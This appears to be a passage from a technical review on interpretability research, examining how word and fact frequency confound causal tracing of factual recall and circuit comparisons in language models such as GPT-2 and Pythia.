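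They used three tests for heuristics. One looked for an overlap between the answer and the subject's name, and found none. In another, they replaced the subject with a word such as "he" or "it" and checked whether the model's original answer was still among its top ten predictions, which was true of 335 prompts. In the third, they gave the model the person's name, said that it was a common name in a certain city or country, and let the model fill in the place. This test flagged 155 prompts, and the last two tests both flagged another 20, for a total of 510. For obscurity, they used a cut-off of 1,000 Wikipedia page views. The two problems overlap:

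| Subject's page views | Flagged for a heuristic | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 172 | 193 | 365 |
| Over 1,000 | 338 | 478 | 816 |

The remaining 28 prompts have no page-view score. Only the 478 prompts with a popular subject and no flag, about 40% of the set, are good candidates for recall from memory.

That number is rough because the tests can be wrong in both directions. The name test uses the full name, so a model that has learned that Astrid Lindgren was Swedish might label "Astrid Lindgren" a common name in Sweden, and its recall would be wrongly counted as a guess. The top-ten criterion also flags many true facts whose answers happen to be common. The tests may also miss guesses, since they found no heuristic in over half of the obscure prompts that the model answered correctly. They flagged obscure prompts only slightly more often than popular ones (47%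 and 41%), and the difference could be due to chance.

Some CounterFact prompts hardly test knowledge of the subject. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject, which should make the right answer less likely. For 22 prompts the noise made it more likely, and for another 37 it lowered the probability by less than 40%. One of these prompts says that someone "professionally plays the sport of ice", which gives away "hockey" whoever the person is. Eight prompts contain the word "not", including one where "French" is marked as the correct ending of "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the".

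### Four kinds of prediction

To study such cases separately, Saynova and colleagues developed PRISM, a method for building a test set for a particular model. It sorts the model's predictions by three criteria. A prediction must complete a fact with an answer of the right type, such as a place for a birthplace. It must be confident, meaning it is among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings of the question. And it must not depend on a heuristic. PRISM classifies a prediction that fails the first criterion as generic language modelling, one that fails the second as guesswork, and one that fails only the third as heuristic recall. A prediction that meets all three and is correct counts as exact fact recall.

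Examples from GPT-2 XL show the differences:

- **Generic language modelling:** "Benjamin later joined a number of" leads to "other".
- **Guesswork:** "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" leads to "Russia", although the right answer is Berlin.
- **Heuristic recall:** "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" leads to "Japan", although no such person exists.
- **Exact fact recall:** "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" leads to "Singapore", which is correct.

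The researchers ran causal tracing on 1,000 prompts of each kind. They also blocked attention from the last position to different parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. The results for GPT-2 XL were:

| Kind of prediction | Where restoring a state helped most | Largest fall, subject blocked | Largest fall, other words blocked |
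|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Last token, late layers | 7% | 50% |
| Guesswork | Last token, late layers | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristic recall | No single place | Almost none | 20% |
| Exact fact recall | Subject's last token, middle MLP blocks | 80% | 15–45% |

Only exact recall shows the pattern the standard account describes. Causal tracing in Llama 2 7B and 13B supported the same conclusions. Geva and colleagues, who didn't separate these cases, had found that blocking attention to the subject caused a fall of up to 60%. That figure lies between the results for guesswork and exact recall, as one would expect if their data mixed the cases.

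The researchers then mixed 330 exact-recall prompts with 340 heuristic ones and 330 guesses. The average again peaked in the middle MLP blocks, although two-thirds of the prompts came from groups that showed no such peak. Someone who saw only this average would draw the standard conclusion about all 1,000 prompts.

One reason is that confident predictions have more probability to lose and regain. An invented case with one confident fact and one guess shows how much this can matter:

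| | Confident fact | Guess | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before and after noise | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.01 | |
| Regained at the subject's last token | 0.40 (50% of the loss) | 0 (0%) | 0.20 (25%) |
| Regained at the prompt's last token | 0.08 (10%) | 0.04 (100%) | 0.06 (55%) |

Averaging raw probabilities makes the subject's last token look more important, while averaging percentages does the same for the prompt's last token. Saynova and colleagues used percentages for their main results. In the mixed sample, this weakened the peak at the subject but didn't remove it. Models tend to be more confident about frequent facts, so averaging raw probabilities gives these facts extra weight, on top of their larger share among correct answers.

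Even PRISM's categories can group together predictions that behave differently. Within heuristic recall, blocking attention to the subject raised the probability of answers that came from the wording of the question and slightly lowered that of answers that came from the sound of a name. Averaging the two partly explains the near-zero effect for the category. In each category, low-probability predictions also depended more on the last token than high-probability ones did.

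### Frequency within PRISM

In PRISM, the kind of prediction varies with the frequency of the subject, which is a version of the problem PRISM was meant to solve. Its exact-recall prompts all have subjects with over 1,000 page views, its guesses have subjects below that limit, and its heuristic prompts use invented names, which the model has presumably never read about.

This leaves open what the peak in the middle MLP blocks means. It may show that the model is retrieving the answer, but it could also appear for any well-known subject, even if the model used a heuristic to answer. Geva and colleagues found that MLP blocks add many kinds of related information to a subject's vector, whatever the question. There is more to add for a famous person, so noise may destroy more at that point and restoring the state may recover more. PRISM can't rule out this explanation because it contains no famous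 subjects with heuristic answers and no obscure subjects with memorized ones.

The results on generic prompts are also inconclusive. These prompts begin with real subjects from Wikipedia and show no peak, but the next word, such as "other", hardly depends on the subject. Invented names also probably split into more tokens than famous ones. The 1,322 exact-recall prompts for GPT-2 XL cover only 191 facts, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,322 separate facts would be. The Llama 2 sets cover more, with about 600 facts each.

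Two of PRISM's results hold regardless of what causes the peak. First, a model can confidently answer a question about an invented person without showing the pattern that the standard account describes, so a confident answer doesn't show that the model recalled it. Second, a group that makes up a third of a sample can determine the shape of the average, whether it differs from the rest in mechanism or only in how famous its subjects are. But PRISM doesn't establish that the peak distinguishes recall from heuristics among equally familiar subjects.

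### Replications of the standard account

Saynova and colleagues regard their exact-recall results as support for the standard account, and tests on newer models have added more. In June 2026, Park and Jo reported causal tracing with CounterFact on four models in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. Two were Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and the others were LLaDA and Dream, diffusion models that fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. In all four, restoring early-to-middle MLP blocks at the subject's last token had a strong effect. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also finds an early effect in LLaDA. Restoring only the early MLP blocks gave a score of 0.917, while restoring only the late ones gave 0.207.

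The pattern varies between models. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), blocking early MLP layers does the most damage in most GPT models and in Llama 3.1 8B, but early attention matters most in most Qwen models and in Llama 3.2 3B. Park and Jo also found that early attention contributes in Qwen, but less than the MLP blocks. The peak's location also depends on the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing places the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20 for three different sentences. The fact's frequency is the same each time, so a shift of a few layers between frequent and rare facts would mean little unless the wording was the same.

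These replications show that the average pattern appears in many models, so it is probably not peculiar to GPT-2. But they don't show whether every fact in CounterFact follows the pattern, because they average over the same mix of famous and obscure subjects, including some prompts that give away the answer.

A circuit that reproduces a model's answers well may still combine separate mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing addition with a task that required recalling which object a prompt had placed in which box. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, while the box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit extracted from an equal mixture of the tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of its connections, 15%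 belonged only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the box circuit and 28% to both. Anyone who didn't know that the data contained two tasks could have mistaken this circuit for one mechanism. The same could happen with a mixture of recalled and guessed facts, although Rai and colleagues didn't test factual recall.

### Designs that control for frequency

Researchers could run a first test with the existing CounterFact prompts by tracing each of the four groups in the table of page views and flags separately, since each group contains at least 172 prompts. If the peak depends on how famous the subject is, it should be about equally strong in both popular groups. If it depends on recall, it should be stronger in the popular group without flags than in the flagged one. The second prediction is less certain, because some flagged prompts about famous people probably involve recall.

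Facts that contradict the obvious cues would better separate recall from guessing. If a model correctly says that someone with a Korean-sounding name was born in Portugal, it can't have relied on the name, and Portugal is too rare an answer to be a likely default. By selecting such facts and checking them with several wordings, researchers could find rare facts that the model knows and compare them with frequent facts without mixing in guesses.

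Calderon and colleagues made a similar comparison but looked only at models' answers. Models recalled rare facts less often than frequent ones even when they had stored both, so limiting a study to stored facts doesn't remove the difference. Tracing how an open-weight model recalls both kinds of fact would show whether it uses the same components for each. Small models have stored few rare facts, and the leading models' weights are secret, so larger open models such as OLMo 3 32B are a reasonable compromise.

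Researchers could also match each memorized fact with one that the model answers by heuristic or guessing. The two facts would have similar counts in the training text, the same relation and wording, and names with the same number of tokens. Researchers would need to decide which count to match, because Nishida and colleagues found that the count for one name and the total for all of a person's names can each predict accuracy. Matching on one could leave a difference in the other. The answer's frequency also matters, since a common answer is easier to guess.

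Lehmann and colleagues' work on comparing quantities offers a way to handle several cues at once. They classified each question by whether popularity, order, word association and the model's own estimates each favoured the right answer. They then kept the same number of questions from each of the 16 resulting combinations, so that popularity favoured the right answer equally often whether or not the other cues did. This method discards a lot of data, because the rarest combination limits how many questions can be kept from each of the others, and it can't control for cues that nobody measured.

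Matching on confidence requires more care. Park and Jo found weaker peaks in diffusion models than in ordinary ones and suspected that a difference in confidence might explain this. They compared facts to which both models gave similar probabilities before the noise, and the peak was still weaker in the diffusion models. The same method could separate the effect of frequency from that of confidence. But if frequent facts have a stronger trace because the model is more confident about them, matching on confidence would remove part of the effect under study, so researchers would need to report results with and without matching.

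A simpler improvement is to report results separately for each frequency band, as Fouilhé and colleagues did for answers about capitals. In the invented example, readers would see effects of 10 points for frequent facts and 2 for rare ones instead of an average of 6.2, and they could calculate the average for any other mix of facts. This corrects for the mix of frequent and rare facts, but half of the correct answers in the rare band would still be guesses. Frequency would also still vary within each band, because page views and word-frequency scores are only rough measures of it. In Pan and Pan's data, differences between levels of difficulty, measured by the number of operations in a problem, accounted for only 42.8% of the gap from filtering.

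Researchers could also group prompts by how the model processes them. Rai and colleagues calculate how much each connection contributes to the answer for each prompt, group prompts with similar contributions, and then extract a circuit for each group. Applied to factual recall, this method could show whether the groups correspond to frequency, to heuristics or to neither. Different circuits still wouldn't prove different mechanisms, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits extracted from one frequency band can work on others.

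None of these designs changes frequency itself. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a study of how recall depends on model size and topic frequency, argues that a direct test of frequency's causal role would require controlled pretraining. Biographies of invented people, which researchers have already used to study learning, are well suited to this. Researchers can give each person a random birthplace, so that the name provides no clue, and decide whether the person appears ten or a thousand times. After enough training, the model should know nearly all the facts in both groups, leaving hardly any wrong answers to filter out. Differences between the two groups' traces would then come from frequency, at least in models small enough to train for the purpose.

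## Circuits that differ by frequency but compute the same thing

Extracting one circuit from common words and another from rare words avoids averaging over the two, but the circuits can look different and still compute the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization. They found on a copying task that even if the two circuits share fewer than half of their edges, we can't conclude that the model uses different mechanisms for common and rare words.

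### Copying words from four frequency bands

In literal sequence copying, a prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. In a shortened example with letters for words, "A B C D … A B C" should continue with D. The words are random, so stored facts don't help.

Bayat Makou and colleagues counted tokens in the Pile and chose 703 lowercase, single-token words from each of four frequency bands, with the same mix of word lengths in each band. Counts vary roughly 3.5-fold within a band and up to about 150-fold across all four. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from one band. A fifth condition, the control, drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

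They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The four larger models copied at least 92.9% of targets correctly in every band, while Pythia-70M copied 30% correctly in the lowest band and 67% in the highest. For each model and condition, they drew words and extracted a circuit three times, which gave 75 circuits.

Their extraction method, ACDC, starts with the whole model and tests one edge at a time. It swaps the signal on that edge for the signal from a corrupted prompt, in which random words from the same band replace the second copy of the first five words. If the model's output probabilities change by less than a threshold, ACDC removes the edge. The researchers set one threshold per model, using only the control condition, so that differences between bands couldn't come from the threshold.

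When a model has redundant edges, tiny differences between prompts can determine which ones ACDC keeps. In a made-up example, edges A and B carry the same information, the model needs only one of them, and ACDC removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than 0.0010. With common words, removing A changes the output by 0.0009, so ACDC removes it and then has to keep B. With rare words, removing A changes the output by 0.0011, so ACDC keeps it and can then remove B. The two circuits share neither edge, although the model works the same way in both cases.

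### Signs of specialization

At first, the circuits did seem to depend on frequency. In the four larger models, circuits from rarer words were bigger. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, circuits kept 3.2% of the model's 80,581 edges in the lowest frequency band and 2.5% in the highest. Circuits from the same band also overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, pairs from the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined edges, compared with 36.6% for pairs from different bands. This difference in overlap was similarly small in every model, but too consistent to be due to chance.

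The researchers also ran each circuit on words from the other bands. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower bands copied 92.1% of the more frequent words correctly, but circuits from the two higher bands copied 71.7% of the less frequent ones. The other four models had a gap in the same direction, of 4.7 to 13.8 percentage points.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to circuit size, because the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. That can't be the reason in Pythia-70M, where circuits from rare words were slightly smaller. The asymmetry there probably arises because the whole model does much worse on rare words.

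### Transfer between bands

To test whether the differences matter, the researchers began with the universal core, the edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions. They then added further edges from one band's circuit and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the other conditions:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the band's own words

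A value near 1 means that the added edges help everywhere, and a value near 0 means that they help only with the band they came from. The results were:

| Model | Share of circuit accuracy from the core alone | Gain on own band | Gain on other conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 71% | 12.2 points | 9.9 points | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 67% | 30.4 | 28.2 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 53% | 45.0 | 43.4 | 96% |
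| Pythia-1B | 45% | 51.3 | 48.5 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 14% | 75.6 | 73.3 | 97% |

A circuit's advantage on its own band is about two points in every model. It looks smaller in larger models only because the total gain is bigger, so the higher percentages there don't mean that the circuits are less specialized.

It is also unclear which edges this test added. The paper describes them as the edges found in only one condition, but also reports that such edges contribute almost nothing. The gains in the table equal the whole gap between the core and the complete circuit, so the test seems to have added every edge outside the core, including those that several conditions share. If so, the test shows that complete circuits work across bands, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the unique edges.

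That evidence also suggests that the circuits compute the same thing. The unique edges copied nothing correctly when the researchers ran them alone, and 87–93% of them appeared in only one of three extractions from the same frequency band. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters. The universal core also contains most of the heads known to perform copying. Some of these heads attend to the preceding word, and others use that information to find the word to copy. All 25 heads in Pythia-1.4B that attend from the end of the prompt to the target belong to the core.

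Repeated extractions gave very different circuits even within a frequency band. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for the same band. Yet in every model, testing a circuit on the words from another extraction changed its accuracy by less than 2% on average. A single ACDC circuit is therefore one of many that would work, and some of its edges are there by chance.

The researchers also replaced the residual stream at the last position of one prompt with that of another, sometimes from a different band, and checked whether the model then gave the other prompt's target. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made a difference of at most 0.4 points. But the replacement worked best near the end of the network, at layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B. By then the residual stream may already contain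 the answer, so replacing it would transfer the answer regardless of how the model had found it. The result shows that the bands share a format for the answer, but it is weaker evidence that they share the steps leading to it.

The remaining two-point advantage on a circuit's own band is statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues suspect that it comes from replacing signals with those of a corrupted prompt, because it shrank to at most 1.2 points when they used zeros instead. But with zeros, the three largest models gave almost no correct answers, which left little room for any advantage. With average signals, the advantage in these models was 5 to 7 points, but the measurements were too noisy for it to be significant. A small real advantage therefore remains possible.

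Circuits from Pythia-1.4B lose only about two points on average on conditions other than their own, but this average hides an asymmetry. Rare-word circuits do well on common words, which offsets the losses of common-word circuits on rare words, because common-word circuits leave out connections that help with rare ones. Since the larger circuits mostly add to the smaller ones, word frequency seems to change how much of the mechanism the model needs rather than make it switch to another.

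### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

Whether a circuit seems to work depends on which signals the researcher leaves intact while testing it. In edge-level evaluation, the circuit's edges carry signals from the real prompt, and all other edges carry signals from the corrupted one. In source-level evaluation, all of a component's outgoing edges carry real signals if at least one of them is in the circuit.

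Consider a model with two components, A and B. A sends signals to B and also directly to the output, and B sends signals to the output. Suppose that the answer depends on the direct edge from A, but a faulty circuit leaves it out:

| Edge | In the circuit | Signal in edge-level evaluation | Signal in source-level evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Yes | Real | Real |
| B to output | Yes | Real | Real |
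| A to output | No | Corrupted | Real |

Edge-level evaluation reveals the error because the answer no longer reaches the output. Source-level evaluation restores the missing edge because A has another edge in the circuit, so the same circuit passes.

In the copying task, the universal core of Pythia-1.4B scored about 12% at the edge level and 85 points higher at the source level. For Pythia-70M, the difference was 22 points. Source-level evaluation can therefore make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect. It also makes two circuits look identical if they have the same components but connect them differently. To compare circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend evaluating at the edge level, extracting several circuits per condition, and testing every circuit on every condition.

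### A task with two real routes

The tests' failure to find separate mechanisms would mean little if they could never detect any. The researchers therefore built a positive control, a task known to involve two mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt told the model either to apply a rule, copying the word that had followed an earlier occurrence of the last word, or to do a lookup, ignoring the rest of the prompt and answering from a fixed table of word pairs learned in training.

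The researchers trained ten small transformers on an equal mixture of the copying task and the table task, and seven learned both. Before extracting any circuits, they switched off parts of these seven models to check that the two tasks used separate mechanisms. In six of them, switching off attention in the upper three of four layers disrupted copying but not the table task, and switching off the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse.

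In these six models, ACDC circuits for the same mechanism shared 79% of their edges and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different mechanisms shared 21%, compared with the 14% expected from their sizes alone. Transfer efficiency between mechanisms was −6%, so the edges for one mechanism did not help with the other.

The tests can detect a clear separation between copying and lookup. But this is an easy case, because one mechanism relies on attention and the other on MLP blocks. The tests would have a much harder time detecting a difference in a large model that uses the same heads for rare and common words but adds a little stored information for the common ones. In the main experiment, the transfer test could reliably detect an own-band advantage only if it was at least about 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model.

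### Subject-verb agreement

A second task tested whether the result was specific to copying. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after a prompt like "The dog near the cats", where the nearer noun suggests the wrong verb. The main comparison used nouns from three frequency bands, matched for length.

Transfer efficiency was 94–99%, and edges found in at least three of five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. But the signs of specialization were also weaker. Circuits from rare nouns weren't consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, where circuits from frequent nouns transferred better. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as repeated extractions from one band. The results on this task therefore confirm that frequency makes little difference to which circuits work, but there was less apparent specialization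 to explain.

Only Pythia-410M showed a significant advantage (1.9 points) for circuits on their own frequency band. The researchers didn't repeat the exchange of internal states on this task.

In both tasks, ACDC keeps or removes an edge for all token positions at once, so two frequency bands could use the same edge at different positions without producing different circuits. It also treats each attention head and MLP block as a single unit, so it can't detect whether rare and common words activate different neurons inside the same block.

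### Neurons that matter for rare tokens

In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) found evidence of this kind of difference in the last MLP block of Pythia and GPT-2 models, including two from the copying experiment. They fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured how much the model's loss on rare tokens changed. When they ranked the neurons by influence, most of those that mattered followed a smooth curve, but the top 1% or so had clearly more influence than the curve predicted. They found no such group for common tokens.

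These rare-token neurons tend to be active together, but they don't seem to receive information by a separate route. The model's attention patterns for rare and common tokens were very similar, with a correlation of 0.89. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, switched off attention heads in Pythia-410M and measured the effect on the neurons' activity. Switching off the most influential head reduced activity by 7.8%, a randomly chosen head by 7.1%, and all the heads in a layer by 42%.

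It is less certain that the neurons don't form a separate module. *Distributed Specialization* reports that these neurons had clustering scores 1.5 to 2.5 times those of randomly chosen neurons in all five models, but the difference was significant only in Pythia-2.8B. Liu found no difference using a score that treats positive and negative correlations separately. These studies also define "rare" differently, from the least frequent 15% of tokens to the least frequent half.

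In *Emergent Specialization* (2025), Liu, Wang and Li followed the neurons through Pythia's training. The neurons had no unusual influence at first, but gradually became more influential than the rest. Some raise the probability of rare tokens and others lower it.

These results are compatible with phantom specialization because the two lines of work examine different levels. If copying a rare word depends on an extra 1% of neurons in the last MLP block, the circuits for rare and common words can contain the same edges to and from that block. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found a frequency effect that may be related. They converted the residual stream into token probabilities after each layer and checked when the prediction settled. It settled 61–72% of the way through the model for common words and 78–90% for rare words. Late MLP blocks contributed slightly more for rare words, but they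 couldn't establish what caused the delay.

One possible explanation is that the attention heads choose which word to copy, while the rare-token neurons correct the model's general tendency to give rare words low probabilities. Switching off those neurons during the copying task would test this.

The choice of unit can reverse a conclusion. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, first from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, then from individual neurons. With heads and blocks, components that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts typically made up 89% of a single prompt's circuit, but with one extraction method, removing another task's circuit damaged performance almost as much as removing the task's own. With neurons, the recurring share fell to 4%, but removing a task's circuit mainly damaged that task. Shared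 components are therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism, though edges are more informative, as the positive control shows.

### The same output from different computations

The opposite mistake is also possible, since a model can produce identical text in different ways. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, studied how Pythia models get stuck repeating a phrase. In one condition, the prompt was the start of an ordinary sentence, and the model began repeating on its own. In the other, the prompt contained the phrase twice, and the model continued the pattern. They chose the prompts so that both conditions produced the same repeated phrase.

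Pythia-1.4B's confidence was high from the first repetition after ordinary text, but rose only gradually when the model was continuing a pattern. Two attention heads supported repetition in both conditions, while others did so in only one. Choosing tokens at random from the likelier candidates often changed what the model repeated after ordinary text, but when the prompt contained several copies of a phrase, the model mostly kept repeating that phrase.

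Bayat Makou and colleagues cite this as an example of real specialization, but it wouldn't meet their standard. Mahaut and Franzon measured which tokens each head favoured, but didn't test whether the heads from one condition could work in the other. The different responses to random sampling are better evidence, although they might partly reflect how confident the model was. The conditions also differ in the prompt, whereas the copying experiment changed only which words filled a fixed pattern.

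Successful transfer also doesn't prove that two circuits compute their answers in the same way. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits for the John-and-Mary task, with a penalty for reusing edges. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared only 96. Both produced the right name every time.

A model might therefore have two complete routes for copying and use one of them more for rare words. A circuit for either route would then work on all words, so a transfer test would show no specialization. Bayat Makou and colleagues can't rule out that Pythia has several independent routes. But if the model consistently favoured different routes for rare and common words, circuits from different frequency bands should overlap much less than circuits from the same band. The difference in overlap was only one to three points.

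### From copying to factual recall

Circuits for copying may transfer unusually well. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing features such as the sentence structure or the number of items, then tested circuits from one variant on another in three models. Both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 of 136 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. All nine pairs for a copying task transferred in both directions, but a circuit for recalling which object was in which box could lose most of its faithfulness when the question was about a different object in the list.

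Edge overlap didn't predict transfer well. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports almost no overlap between GPT-2 small's circuits for two templates of the subject-verb task, and concludes that the model uses different circuits for them. That may be right, but a lack of overlap alone can't show that the computations differ.

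The closest comparison for facts comes from *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (Ou, Yao and colleagues, 2025). Ou and colleagues trained small language models further on biographies of invented people, then extracted separate circuits for facts that appeared once, two to five times, or six to 27 times. Circuits from rare facts did well on frequent facts, but circuits from frequent facts did poorly on rare ones. Ou and colleagues infer that the circuits could recall facts, but that the models had represented the rare ones poorly.

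The pattern resembles the asymmetry in copying but probably has a different cause. The larger Pythia models copied rare words almost perfectly, so a circuit that failed on rare words must have left out part of what the models use to copy them. The models in Ou and colleagues' experiment hadn't learned the rare facts well, so we can learn little from their result about how a model retrieves a rare fact it has stored. This limitation matters for the leading models because Calderon and colleagues found that these models store most rare facts but often fail to recall them.

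Copying also avoids a problem in studies of factual recall, where a model's correct answer may be either recalled or guessed. Circuits from rare and frequent facts might fail to transfer only because one group of correct answers contains more guesses.

Even if such circuits did transfer, the model could still be looking up every answer, because a circuit that includes an MLP block includes all the facts stored in that block.
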